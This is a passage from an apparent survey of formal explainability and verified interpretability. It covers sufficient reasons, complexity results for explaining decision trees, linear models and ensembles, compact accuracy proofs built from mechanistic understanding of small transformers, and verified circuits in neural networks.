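| accelerator pressed | 1 of 4 |
| obstacle near | 2 of 4 |
| detected, accelerator pressed | 1 of 2 |
| accelerator pressed, near | 1 of 2 |
| detected, near | 2 of 2 |
| all three | 1 of 1 |

"Detected and near" is a sufficient reason for braking, whatever the state of the accelerator. All three facts together are also sufficient, as the full set of features always is, so people usually look for the smallest sufficient reason. A driver could instead ask for the fewest changes that would have prevented the braking. Here one change is enough, such as moving the obstacle far away.

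A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the output with at least a chosen probability. At a threshold of 70 per cent, "detected" is enough, because the car brakes in three of the four combinations of the other two inputs. Barceló and colleagues count all combinations equally, but in practice they rarely occur equally often. If drivers press the accelerator in 10 per cent of cases and half of all obstacles are far away, independently of each other, the car brakes in 95 per cent of cases when it detects something. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) studies this kind of explanation.

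*Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that only need to hold for inputs from the data distribution. For example, if the car's sensors never detect distant obstacles, then "detected" alone is a sufficient reason, with no need for a probabilistic guarantee. The explanation is shorter, but it depends on that claim about the sensors.

An ordinary sufficient reason is a worst-case guarantee like local robustness, except that some pixels may change completely while the rest stay fixed. A verifier can check either kind of guarantee. But a sufficient reason doesn't have to be useful to people as an explanation, and for a camera image it may be a set of several thousand pixels.

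### How hard explanations are to compute

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if that question is computationally easier to answer for the first class. They note that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they don't claim that theirs is the right one. By their definition, a decision tree with a million branches is still interpretable for several questions.

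*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. The table shows both sets of results. "Fast" means the time grows at most polynomially with model size.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network, or ensemble of trees or linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
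| Can at most k changes alter the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many combinations give a certain output? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The third question is the hardest of the yes-or-no questions for networks because answering it means determining whether there is some set for which every combination works. Problems of this "some, then every" form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is harder than NP. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions.

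A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. To find its smallest sufficient reason, a program calculates how far each feature could push the total towards the threshold, then fixes the most influential features first until the rest can't change the output. For a tree, a program can quickly check whether a given set of features is sufficient by visiting the branches compatible with it, but there are exponentially many sets to try. Counting the inputs that produce a given output, however, is fast for trees and hard for linear models. Whether a tree or a linear model is more interpretable therefore depends on the question being asked.

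For networks, a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped is easier to compute than the smallest sufficient reason, though it may be larger. A program can start with all the features and try to remove them one at a time, using a verifier to check whether the rest are still sufficient. An image of 784 pixels needs 784 of these checks, each of which is a full verification task.

This procedure relies on a sufficient reason staying sufficient when features are added to it. Probabilistic reasons lack this property. In the braking example, fixing "accelerator pressed" as well as "detected" lowers the share of combinations in which the car brakes from 75 to 50 per cent.

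### Do explanations of parts combine?

Sufficient reasons for separate components can be combined. If one set of features fixes the radar system's output and another fixes the camera system's output, the two sets together fix both outputs, and therefore anything the controller computes from them. This follows from the definition of a sufficient reason.

The combined reason may be larger than necessary, though. Suppose the car brakes when either the radar or the camera reports an obstacle. If both report one, the combined reason contains both reports, although either would have been enough. Finding the smallest reason requires analysing the components together.

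Bassan and colleagues show how hard this can be. The smallest sufficient reason for one linear model is fast to find, but the problem becomes intractable for an ensemble of just two. One can see why by supposing that the ensemble answers "yes" only if both models do. The first model can require the selected weights to add up to at least T, and the second can require them to add up to at most T. A "yes" then means that some of the weights add up to exactly T, and deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. (This argument needs weights with many digits.)

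Ensembles with few trees are easier. With three trees of 100 end points each, a program can go through all one million combinations. With 20 such trees there are 10⁴⁰ combinations, so keeping the trees small doesn't help if there are many of them. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) takes the same approach to additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature.

Probabilistic reasons may not combine even in the weaker sense. Suppose "detected" explains the braking at the 70 per cent threshold, and the explanation of another component's output includes "accelerator pressed". With both facts fixed, the car brakes in only half of the combinations, so the combined set no longer explains the braking.

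### Understanding that shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of how a network works to prove a bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The accuracy is an average over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences.

Analysis of the weights showed that the networks give an integer about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, and then copy whatever they attend to. In the sequence 62, 62, 62, 63, the largest number gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3) ≈ 53 per cent of the attention, and the three 62s share the rest. A proof that covers close cases like this has little room for approximation.

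One shortcut is to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. This works because the network's output depends on an attention-weighted average of contributions from the numbers it reads. If it gives the right answer when the smaller numbers are all 5s and when they are all 20s, it also gives the right answer for a mixture of 5s and 20s. Shorter proofs also use the discovery about attention and replace large tables of weights with simple approximations. The proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation weakens the bound without making it false.

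| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one method of tightening the bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| A short proof with a cruder error bound for one component | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

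The second proof seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it loses less than 5 percentage points and needs about 4 million times fewer operations. For four numbers, running every sequence is still feasible, so the shorter proofs are unnecessary. For ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences, but the work in the second proof would grow only about sixfold.

The short proofs tended to give tighter bounds for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations of a network's mechanism. A tight bound shows that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof shows that it is simple.

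The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. When they replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation, each error was small, but the worst-case bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound on accuracy became useless. The same problem occurs in chains of components, but here it arises within a single-layer network. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't add up in practice. If so, better understanding would not be enough to shorten the proofs.

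Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of typical error might replace worst-case bounds, though such estimates would not prove a model's accuracy. They leave larger models and more complex tasks to future work.

### Circuits with guarantees

A less ambitious goal is to find a circuit, meaning a set of parts of a network that produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activity of all other parts with fixed values, such as zero, and compare the output with that of the whole network, usually only on sampled inputs.

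Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require agreement throughout a region. If G is the whole network and C is the circuit, then

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen images.

This condition compares two computations on the same input, so they run the network and the circuit side by side and use α,β-CROWN to check the pair. Their search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the condition. They compared it with a search that checks only samples, using 100 circuits for each type of image.

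| Images | Sampled circuits that met the condition | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiway | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits met the condition because the search keeps only circuits that pass. The more informative results are that most of the sampled circuits failed and that the verified ones were only slightly larger. The sampled search took less than a second.

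The fixed values chosen for the parts outside the circuit also matter. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues found circuits by setting these parts to zero or to their average values, then let those parts take any values they could have for inputs in the region. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits still agreed with the network.

They follow the common convention that smaller circuits are more interpretable, but "smallest" has several meanings. In one of their examples, a network combines six parts by exclusive or, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first part outputs x₂, the second and third both output x₁, and the whole network outputs x₂. The circuit made of these three parts is correct because the two copies of x₁ cancel. It is smallest in the sense that removing any one part breaks it, but removing the second and third together leaves a correct circuit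 with only one part.

If adding parts can never break a circuit, removing parts one at a time finds a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when they check the circuit against a wide enough range of values for the other parts. Even then, a different circuit may be smaller.

A verified circuit shows which parts of a network are enough to reproduce its output near certain images, but not what those parts compute. An engineer could still use the circuit in a proof. If its distance estimate is at most 48 metres throughout a region, and the whole network's estimate stays within 1 metre of the circuit's there, the network's estimate is at most 49 metres. But proving the 1-metre bound requires analysing the whole network together with the circuit, which is likely to take longer than checking the 49-metre limit directly. Using the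 circuit saves time only if engineers want to prove many properties for the same region, and only if the network is small enough for today's verifiers.
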